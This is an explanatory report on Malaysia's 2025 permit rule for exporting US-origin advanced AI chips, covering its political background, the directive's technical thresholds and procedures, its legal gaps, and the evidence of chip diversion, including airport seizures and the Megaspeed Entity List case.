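# Malaysia's trade ministry under Tengku Zafrul Aziz and its permit rule for AI chips

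## Why did Malaysia restrict the movement of AI chips in July 2025?

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to ship high-performance AI chips of US origin out of the country or through it. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), then under Tengku Zafrul Aziz, announced the rule the same day in a statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025).

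An advanced AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train AI models, and data centres use them to run the finished models for customers. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. Its chips usually cross borders inside servers from makers such as Dell and Supermicro, so customs officers searching for chips mostly have to look for servers.

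Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China, arguing that the chips would help the Chinese military develop weapons and help the state run mass surveillance. In 2023 it extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop smuggling, according to *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. Malaysia was not among them, so a seller could ship an Nvidia H100, one of the standard chips for training AI, to most Malaysian buyers without a US licence. US law still forbade the buyer to send it on to China without one.

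Both countries' rules depend on how the goods move. An export is a shipment of goods out of a country. If a plane carrying servers from Taiwan to Hong Kong stops in Kuala Lumpur and flies on with the cargo still aboard, the servers are in transit through Malaysia. If workers move them to another aircraft there, that is transshipment. If a Malaysian company imports a server, keeps it for a month and then sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, the shipment is an export under Malaysian rules. American lawyers call it a re-export because the server came to Malaysia from another country and is now going to a third.

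In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, eased its licence reviews for sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, points out that the change covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for re-exports to China from countries such as Malaysia. A Chinese buyer therefore has some chance of getting an H200 from the United States, but almost no chance of getting one lawfully from Malaysia.

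### The ministry and its minister

Tengku Zafrul's ministry, MITI, has two jobs that conflict here. The first is to attract business, and MITI describes its purpose as making Malaysia "a preferred destination for quality investments". Its agency, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), promotes and approves projects that include data centres. MITI's second job is to administer the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the export-control law that parliament wrote to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Washington wanted Malaysia to police the chips, and MITI also led the 2025 tariff negotiations with Washington, according to the news site The Vibes.

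Zafrul ran CIMB Group, one of the largest banks in Southeast Asia, from 2015 until March 2020, when he became finance minister at the start of the pandemic. A profile on the World Bank's site, *Tengku Datuk Seri Utama Zafrul Tengku Abdul Aziz*, credits him with eight stimulus and aid packages worth RM530 billion during his 31 months at the finance ministry. He took over the trade ministry on 3 December 2022. He sat in parliament as an appointed senator, a position limited to two terms. His second term ended on 2 December 2025, according to The Star's *Tengku Zafrul bids farewell to Dewan Negara as two-term senatorship ends*, and he left the ministry at the same time. Johari Abdul Ghani has been minister since 17 December 2025.

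Zafrul, who brought in the permit rule as trade minister, has chaired MIDA, the agency that recruits data centres, since 3 December 2025. He has also been senior political adviser to Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim since 4 March 2026.

### From February to July 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a powerful and cheap AI model, and US officials began to look into whether it had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore, Fortune reported. DeepSeek says it bought its chips before the controls applied. Malaysia then came under suspicion as a possible next stop on the route.

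Zafrul responded to the smuggling allegation in a television interview on 5 February. The national news agency's report, Ahmad Rashid's *Malaysia Committed To Export Controls, Denies AI Chip Smuggling Claims To China*, called his response a denial in its headline, but his quoted words were more cautious. He said that the government took the allegation seriously and did not want anyone to exploit Malaysia's position as a semiconductor and logistics hub, and that Malaysian policy "aligns with control measures" of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. MITI's own answers a few weeks later showed that this last claim was untrue for AI chips.

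On 3 March Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that Malaysia might not have been the final destination of servers sent there from Singapore. Singapore had just charged three men with fraud over the servers, in a case worth about US$390 million. Later that month Zafrul told the Financial Times, in remarks also carried in The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment involving Nvidia chips. It also wanted Malaysia to make sure that the servers reached their data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul had set up a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules for data centres. He warned that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not", since chips pass through chipmakers, server makers, suppliers and buyers.

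He and his ministry also disclosed two things at that time that matter more for what followed. Zafrul said investigators had found no evidence that the servers in the Singapore case ever arrived at the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. That is what one would expect to find after diversion, the delivery of controlled goods to someone other than the declared user. In answers to the newspaper's business desk, he also maintained that Malaysia had not violated the Strategic Trade Act in the case, apparently because, as MITI explained, the chips were not on the Strategic Items List, the list of goods that need a permit because of what they are. On that reading, the Act did not ordinarily cover AI chips at all.

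In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for certain cutting-edge chips, according to the law firm Masuda Funai. The rule would have capped how much computing power most countries, including Malaysia, could import. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Until it did, the United States did not cap Malaysia's imports or require licences for most buyers, and US officials depended heavily on their Malaysian counterparts to monitor the chips after they arrived.

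On 4 July Bloomberg reported plans for a replacement that would cover two countries. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025), the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, so that China could not obtain them through intermediaries there. The anonymous sources said that the draft could still change. The longer text in Free Malaysia Today describes provisions meant to limit the damage. Companies with headquarters in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could keep shipping without a licence for a few months, and exemptions would protect the Southeast Asian plants that package chips for the whole industry. Bloomberg also noted that Malaysian officials had already pledged to scrutinise chip imports, and that the draft indicated Washington was still worried.

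Ten days later, MITI announced the permit rule under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a catch-all control for goods that are not on the Act's list. MITI described the rule as a way to "close regulatory gaps" while it reviewed whether to add the chips to the list.

In the same week that MITI imposed the permit rule, Zafrul told a press conference on the ministry's second quarter that Malaysia had yet to find evidence of large-scale smuggling. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *No evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul*, left out "large-scale". He suggested that the data-centre boom had pushed up demand for chips and that this might have caused concern abroad. His officials were working with customs, the police, the communications regulator and the Americans, and would act if they found evidence. The rule and his statement are compatible, but together they suggest that the ministry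 was responding more to suspicion in Washington than to anything it had found at its own ports.

### The tariff talks and the trade agreement

Malaysia was also in a larger dispute with the United States over tariffs. In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most trading partners, and in a letter of 7 July he set Malaysia's rate at 25% from 1 August. Malaysia introduced the permit rule a week after the letter, less than three weeks before the tariff was due to take effect.

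The talks ended in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Anwar and Trump signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, while Zafrul was still minister. It set the US tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%. Much of Article 5.2 concerns export controls. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls" that the United States has in force, and to keep Malaysian companies from weakening those controls or backfilling, which means supplying what American firms may not. Malaysia must also cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers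 its own export controls.

This goes well beyond Malaysia's position in July. MITI's statement on the permit rule referred to "multilaterally agreed commitments", meaning controls that many countries adopt together, and the US limits on AI chips are not of that kind. Article 5.2 does leave Malaysia some room, because Malaysia is to align "through its domestic regulatory process" and the article sets no date and names no product. A separate clause on transshipment, in Article 5.3, concerns the evasion of US tariffs, not chips. The joint statement on MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* page also notes deals for Malaysia to buy American semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment worth an estimated US$150 billion.

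The agreement does not appear to be in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. MITI told parliament on 4 February 2026 that this exchange had not yet happened, according to Bernama's *ART Will Only Come Into Force After Malaysia, US Exchange Notices* (2026). On 20 February, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. Johari, by then minister, declared the agreement "null and void" on 15 March. His government backed away from that statement the next day and reconfirmed its position on 17 March, as CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* recounts. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) observed that week that neither side had produced the written notice needed to formally end the deal. Griffith University's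 *Malaysia and the United States* describes the agreement as never ratified.

Article 5.2 probably does not bind Malaysia in law, but American negotiators can still count compliance with it for or against the country. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and left open a rate of up to 25% if consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory. Johari, who had called the deal void in March, now insisted that Washington keep to its 19% rate, according to the headline of Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Washington will not settle the final rate until the first quarter of 2027, and for now only a 10% tariff over forced labour applies.

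### Concession, pre-emption or reputation

MITI said it introduced the rule to close regulatory gaps, but that doesn't explain why it acted in July 2025. The ministry had known since at least March that AI chips were missing from its list.

One explanation is that Malaysia was making a concession to Washington. The requests Zafrul described in March and the tariff deadline both support this. Oh Ei Sun, an analyst at the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia, said at the time that the US was taking the issue very seriously and that Malaysia was acting accordingly "because we value our overall relationship with the US". Zafrul's later defence of the trade agreement shows how he weighed such concessions. He said that facing the 25% tariff without a deal would cost almost RM30 billion a year, and that he "would rather be criticised for moving quickly to save factories", Bernama reported.

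There is no sign that the Americans asked for this particular rule. By Zafrul's account, they wanted Malaysia to monitor incoming shipments and make sure that servers stayed in their data centres. A permit for outgoing chips does only part of this. MITI insisted in *Sovereignty Maintained, Due Process Observed in Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* (2025) that Malaysia did not have to amend any law as a precondition for signing. The July rule could still have been a concession, because it used a power already in the Act and so required no amendment.

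The reported US draft better explains the timing. MITI acted nearly four months after Zafrul announced his task force, but only ten days after Bloomberg's story. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* made the same connection the day MITI acted. A ministry that could not wait to amend its list would also use the catch-all provision. Malaysia had good reason to prefer its own rule, too. An American licence requirement would have delayed chips entering the country for its data centres, whereas the permit rule applies to chips leaving it, which is why Oh expected local data-centre projects to be unaffected.

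The evidence that Malaysia was trying to head off the US rule is circumstantial. Officials may have had a text ready since the spring, and the tariff letter of 7 July falls inside the same ten days, so the timing alone does not rule out a concession in the tariff talks. The content of the measure makes that explanation somewhat less likely, because it was a small concession next to what Malaysia signed in October but well suited to persuading Washington that it could leave the Malaysian border to Malaysia.

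Zafrul and MITI consistently expressed concern for Malaysia's reputation as a trading hub from February onwards, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. The July statement told companies to respect the international obligations that apply to them or risk "secondary sanctions", penalties that a government imposes on foreign firms for dealing with its targets. Malaysia has a lot to lose from such sanctions because its economy depends on shipping electronics for foreign companies. This concern was as strong in March as in July, so it cannot explain the rule's timing, but it helps explain why the industry welcomed the rule. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, said that the rule reaffirmed the country's commitment as a trusted hub and that many firms had already begun internal audits, according to Khoo Mohd Sani's *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures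 Malaysia's Compliance, Credibility*. His one complaint was that companies still did not know what they had to report or what would count as notifying the authorities.

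## What does the permit rule require, and what does it leave out?

The rule's legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is two pages long, with a four-page technical annex. Vimala Murugan signed it as Strategic Trade Controller, the official who runs the permit system under the Strategic Trade Act. MITI issued a revised version on 8 December 2025, in the fortnight between Zafrul's departure and Johari's appointment.

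### The list and the catch-all

Malaysia passed the Act to meet an obligation that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 placed on every member state in 2004, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*. The Act gives the ministry two ways to control a product.

The stronger control is a listing, in which the trade minister adds an item to the Strategic Items List by an order in the Gazette, the government's official journal. Nobody may then export, tranship or bring the item in transit without a permit, whatever the buyer wants it for. Malaysia models the list on the European Union's, according to MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a set of slides for a seminar in Singapore. The American limits on AI chips are unilateral, which probably explains why the chips were never added to the list.

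Section 12, the catch-all control, covers unlisted items. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the text that went before parliament, requires an exporter to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting such an item if they have told him, or he otherwise knows or has reason to believe, that it "will or may be used for a restricted activity". A restricted activity is anything that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or any participation in transactions with people engaged in such work. The authorities then decide whether the export may go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

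The Controller can declare a product under section 12 without a Gazette order and can withdraw the declaration just as easily. Murugan declared ball bearings in December 2024 and isocyanates, a group of industrial chemicals, in August 2025. MITI rescinded the isocyanate directive in May 2026.

MITI does not appear to have added AI chips to the list since it promised a review in July 2025. The latest amendment to the list took effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive (MITI, *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*). When Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the chip controls in July 2026, it still described them as licensing for "unlisted strategic goods" (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

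Changes to the Act itself are also overdue. MITI consulted companies in January 2025 on 33 amendments and five new provisions, and hoped to bring them into force on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Malaysia*. One amendment would let MITI list an item by notification, without a Gazette order. Another would give port and civil aviation officers powers to enforce the Act. By November 2025, MITI's slides gave only the year 2026, with the date still to be decided. In its notices on the Act, up to and including October's *Invitation to STA 2010 Client's Day and STA 2010 Clinic (Southern Region)* (2026), MITI has announced neither an amended Act nor a new list.

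### Which chips count

Annex I of the directive defines an advanced AI chip by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures raw speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of steps, in trillions per second, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Their advertised speeds usually include this doubling, so TPP can usually be calculated by multiplying the datasheet's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. In the directive's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Datasheets often also quote a "sparse"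 speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros, but the directive counts only the "dense" speed, which the chip reaches without skipping them.

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, which is the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. This measure covers smaller chips that have a lot of computing power for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers.

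A chip falls under category 3U090 if it fits any row below.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3U090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3U090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3U090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3U090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Malaysia took these definitions from the US export regulations. Its category 3U090 mirrors the US category 3A090, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out. The directive attaches the same duties to 3U090.a and 3U090.b. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards are exempt but the most powerful are not.

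Since the chips are usually shipped inside servers, category 4U090 matters at least as much in practice. It covers any computer, electronic assembly or component containing even one chip that meets the thresholds. But the formula adds up processing units only within a single chip, so a server full of chips that each fall just short stays outside the rule. The remaining codes in the annex apply the same thresholds to goods that also fall under other headings, such as encryption equipment.

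The commonly quoted speed of an Nvidia H100 is about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the top threshold, so the chip's density does not matter.

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits. At the usual figure of about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, its TPP is 296 × 8, or about 2,370, which is just over 1% below the 2,400 threshold. A chip below that threshold is covered only if its density is at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9 (its TPP divided by a die area of roughly 814 square millimetres). If those figures are right, the directive would not apply to a Malaysian company exporting H20s. Neither formula accounts for memory, which also affects how fast a chip can run a trained model.

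### From form to permit

Wong Siew Hai complained in July 2025 that companies did not know what to report. MITI had a form for them by mid-August, and its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* explains how to use it.

Suppose a trading company in Penang wants to sell twenty H100 servers to a buyer in Jakarta. It first classifies the product, using the manufacturer's specifications and the US export classification number. Because the servers are above the thresholds, the company emails a completed AI Chips Assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, the MITI office that administers the Act, at least 30 days before shipping. A company that cannot tell whether its product meets the thresholds must also send the form. Products below the thresholds follow the ordinary export procedure.

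The company lists the model, maker, quantity and country of origin on the form, and states whether that country has authorised the re-export. It names the end user and says whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned or flagged it. The company also gives the route, the carrier and the expected dates. The Secretariat replies by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit.

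If it does, the company applies for one and also attaches a re-export licence from the originating country and the manufacturer's classification. The licence requirement may be the most effective part of the rule, because BIS presumes that it will refuse licences to re-export these chips from Malaysia to China. A company that wants to ship them there will therefore seldom be able to complete its application. The form's checklist requires the US licence only "if applicable", which allows for destinations where American law requires none.

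The general permit rules then apply. The Secretariat aims to decide within five working days of receiving a complete application, and a single-use permit is valid for up to six months, according to MITI's *FAQ*. The holder must submit a statement verifying delivery within two months of the export and keep its records for at least six years.

Since 3 December 2025, companies that ship often have been able to apply for a bulk permit, which covers repeated shipments to one country, or a multiple-use permit, which covers several countries. To qualify, they need an Internal Compliance Program, a set of in-house screening procedures that MITI has approved. Either permit can last up to two years, and MITI decides case by case. Holders keep their delivery statements and hand them over only on request. This saves work for manufacturers with steady customers, but it makes MITI depend more heavily on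 the companies. In its slides, MITI describes such programmes as placing "a large part of the responsibility on export control" on the business.

The rule applies in free industrial zones and free commercial zones, where customs treatment is lighter and companies make or trade goods for export. MITI tells companies to watch for goods going to these zones with no clear onward destination. The other red flags in its guideline are large transactions with new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, and an unusually high number of chips for a data centre without a clear purpose.

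An individual who breaks section 12 intentionally or knowingly faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are halved if the offender acted without intent or knowledge. In the 2010 bill, the same figures were minimums. Mohd Yusof (2017), then the Controller, told companies in *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* that an amendment had turned the Act's minimum penalties into maximum ones, and suggested that this might attract more foreign investment. The same amendment introduced compounding, which lets an offender settle a case by paying.

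### Does every exporter have to ask?

MITI announced in July 2025 that "all exports, tranships and transits" of high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit. The directive is narrower, requiring notice only from someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity, meaning one connected with weapons of mass destruction.

The rule came about because Washington was worried about Chinese companies buying chips for AI, but it may not require Malaysian sellers to report such sales. On a plain reading, a company selling H100s to a Chinese buyer that wants to train a chatbot does not have to notify anyone if it has no reason to suspect that the buyer is building a missile, according to *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a briefing by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim. Baker McKenzie reads the directive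 the same way and questions how closely MITI will scrutinise sales to Chinese technology companies for AI applications.

Unlike the directive, the ministry's guideline does not mention suspicion, so a company fills in the form whenever its chip meets the thresholds. Rahmat Lim puts the condition back in its own list of steps, advising clients to send the form only if the shipment may also involve a restricted activity.

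MITI has some arguments for the broader reading. Its FAQ and slides both give a third trigger for section 12, which is that the authorities have informed the exporter. The ministry could argue that the directive informs every exporter that these chips "may be used" in a restricted activity, so none can plead ignorance. It could also rely on the second half of the definition. If a buyer works on weapons programmes, selling to it may count as a transaction with a person engaged in such work, even if the chips are for something harmless. That might cover sales to some Chinese companies with military customers, though hardly all of them.

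The directive's text seriously weakens the argument about informing exporters. It lists only knowledge and suspicion as triggers, and MITI kept that wording when it revised the document in December 2025, four months after Rahmat Lim had publicly pointed out the problem. The directive on ball bearings uses almost identical language. If declaring a product under section 12 were enough to make every shipment notifiable, every ball bearing of the declared types that leaves Malaysia would be notifiable, and it is hard to believe that MITI intended that.

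The lower penalties in Malaysia's bill for acting without knowledge don't solve the problem either. They apply to someone who did not know that exporting without a permit was unlawful, but only if that person also failed to give a notice required by section 12. Section 12 requires no notice from someone who has no suspicion about weapons.

The narrow reading is probably the better legal interpretation, but MITI tells companies to follow the broad one. Most legitimate businesses will likely send the form anyway, because emailing it takes little effort and a wrong guess could cost millions of ringgit. The doubt matters more if prosecutors charge someone who didn't send the form, since the defence could admit the shipment and still deny that section 12 applied. Prosecutors might have an easier case over a false customs declaration. Listing the chips would remove the doubt, because exporters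 would then need a permit whatever they knew.

The announcement and the directive also differ on the origin of the chips they cover. As both law firms note, the directive covers chips from any country if they meet the thresholds. A Chinese-designed processor of the same power would fall under it. However, the re-export licence requirement fits American chips best, and MITI does not explain what an exporter should attach if the country of origin issues no such licence.

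### Outside the rule

The directive applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. A foreign ship or aircraft that merely crosses Malaysian territory in accordance with international law does not count as in transit.

The Act does not cover imports. MITI says in its FAQ that the Secretariat has no authority to issue import permits, and refers importers to customs and other agencies. The permit system therefore produces no record of how many advanced chips have entered the country, which makes it difficult to notice when some go missing. US officials had asked for this kind of monitoring in March 2025. The directive also does not apply when one Malaysian company sells a server to another, so chips can change hands several times inside the country before anyone has to fill in a form.

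The permit rule may also leave out middlemen. The directive does not cover brokering, which is arranging a sale between two other countries, and the 2010 bill requires brokers to register only for items on the strategic items list. Under that wording, a dealer in Kuala Lumpur could arrange for H100s to go from Singapore to Shenzhen without falling under the directive or the bill. But according to MITI's background paper on the Act, registration also extends to brokers of unlisted items, so this gap is less certain than the one for imports.

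The rule also does not require anyone to tell MITI who uses the chips that stay in Malaysia. An exporter must name the end user of a shipment, but the operator of a Malaysian data centre exports nothing and does not have to identify its customers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Johari explained why the government had no plans to investigate a particular operator. He said of a company that buys chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. The same day he said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, and that it expected applicants to disclose who would run each site and how many chips they would bring in.

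The Act also appears not to cover remote access, the use of chips in a data centre abroad over a network. Malaysia's bill defines export as taking items out of the country by land, sea or air, or transmitting technology abroad, and it defines technology as information, data and software for designing, developing, producing or using another item. A company in Shanghai that rents time on H100s in Johor receives the results of its own calculations, and the chips stay in Johor. Renting out the computing power would therefore not seem to need a permit, though some transfers of technical data over the same connection could. Washington has begun to restrict this business under its own rules. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Johari has asked Washington to clarify how those rules apply to data-centre services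 for third parties.

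## How much diversion has been found, and has the rule stopped it?

Malaysian customs has announced two large seizures of AI servers since the permit rule began, both at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. Officers took 102 servers worth about RM102 million (US$25 million). These seizures are the strongest evidence that smugglers use Malaysia, but they are little help in estimating how much gets through, because Malaysia does not know how many advanced AI chips enter the country.

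The other evidence is weaker, and much of it concerns events before July 2025. The table runs from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows about Malaysia | When the events took place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customs seizures | Someone tried to move servers through the airport without permits | June and October 2026 |
| Criminal charges in Singapore and the United States | Officials allege that sellers used Malaysia as a route or a false destination | 2022 to mid-2025 |
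| Entity List | US officials see a risk of diversion at two Malaysian companies | Investigation from 2024, listing in November 2026 |
| Press investigations | One of those companies reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba | Chips probably bought before July 2025 |
| Research estimates | No separate figure for Malaysia | 2024 |

### The airport seizures

On 5 June 2026, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The servers had arrived by air and were due to leave for another Asian country. Their paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Zulkifli Muhammad, then the airport's customs director, valued the servers at RM52.9 million and said that re-exporting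 them required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act.

On 15 October officers found another 30 servers in the free trade zone, this time declared as "electronic components" and worth RM49.5 million. Zulkifli's successor, Aspalila Ag Tuah, said the shipment had come from one Asian country and was bound for another, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The October servers were worth about RM1.65 million each, compared with about RM735,000 for the June ones, so they probably contained newer chips or more chips per server.

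Customs suspects that the same syndicate sent both shipments. Aspalila linked it to at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than RM100 million. The June and October shipments alone were worth RM102.4 million, so either the other seizures were worth little or her total was a rough minimum. She declined to say where the chips came from or where they were going, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs has not publicly named China as the destination in either case, though it is the obvious guess.

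For each shipment, customs called in a Malaysian company to assist the investigation. The news reports of the two announcements mention no arrests or charges. If prosecutors bring a case, they may prefer to rely on the false declarations.

Both shipments were only passing through Malaysia, and nothing in the announcements suggests that the servers had ever been inside a Malaysian data centre. The seizures are therefore evidence about the use of the airport as a stopover. They don't show whether companies import chips for data centres in Johor and later send them on.

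### Criminal cases in Singapore and the United States

The Singapore fraud case, worth about US$390 million, concerns sales in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors accuse the defendants of deceiving server suppliers about who would end up using the servers. Because the charge is fraud, not illegal export, prosecutors can win without proving where the servers went. Singapore has since charged the finance chief of a local technology firm, the fourth executive charged in its Nvidia investigation, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

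Singapore said the servers had gone to Malaysia, but Zafrul said investigators found no sign of them at the supposed buyer's data centre. If both statements are right, somebody used a Malaysian address to hide the real buyer. The statements don't show whether the servers passed through Malaysia or went somewhere else.

American prosecutors have alleged in two cases that AI chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China. They allegedly sent the chips from their company in El Monte, California, through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore between October 2022 and July 2025. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four more people over Nvidia chips that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged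 shipments included 400 A100s, an older model, sent between October 2024 and January 2025.

These allegations concern a period when Malaysia required no permit for such goods, so they cannot show whether the rule worked. The rule does now cover this kind of shipment through freight companies. The allegations support the view that Malaysia had a smuggling problem when Zafrul said there was no evidence of a large one, though 400 older chips are hardly "large-scale".

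### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

By far the largest allegations concern Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Critics accuse the group of physically smuggling Nvidia chips from Southeast Asia to China, and also of running chips in Malaysia for Chinese customers to use remotely.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean officers and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Commerce and Justice departments gave this timeline in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*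 (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Bot Mutiny found no report of charges against the company.

On 10 November Johari, the trade minister, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Two days later he repeated that the government had no plans to investigate it.

A day later, MITI denied that it had cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left the country and, if so, whether lawfully. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but MITI described these visits as regular monitoring that no company should take as clearance (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The ministry also would not confirm that any chips had been brought in.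 Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) paraphrases it as looking into chips brought into Malaysia, "if any".

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review re-exports itself under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The police had apparently been looking into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, in a Malaysiakini headline linked from that report. This does not necessarily contradict Johari, since the police may have been looking at other companies.

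The governments also disagree about how much they cooperated. The American statement describes a joint inspection in Singapore in June 2025. Singapore's authorities said on 12 November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other firms, Teoh reported. If that is so, it's easier to believe that Malaysia had received little information from Washington.

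On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. It will by default refuse applications for licences to supply them. The legal basis is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny points out, BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place, which chips might have been involved or where they went. A committee of officials can list a company on this basis without a trial or advance notice, so the listing is much weaker evidence than a conviction.

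BIS placed three of the seven companies in Malaysia. MITI corrected this on 24 November, saying that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion are Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed and, according to MIDA's records, neither runs a data centre in Malaysia nor rents space in one. MITI also said that MIDA, which Zafrul now chairs, would warn every data-centre operator about the seven companies and recommend refusing them space, hosting and other services (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). A fortnight earlier, MITI's minister, Johari, had seen no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix.

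Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said the company takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously and welcomes "appropriate government scrutiny", according to AsiaOne. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its chip business. One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

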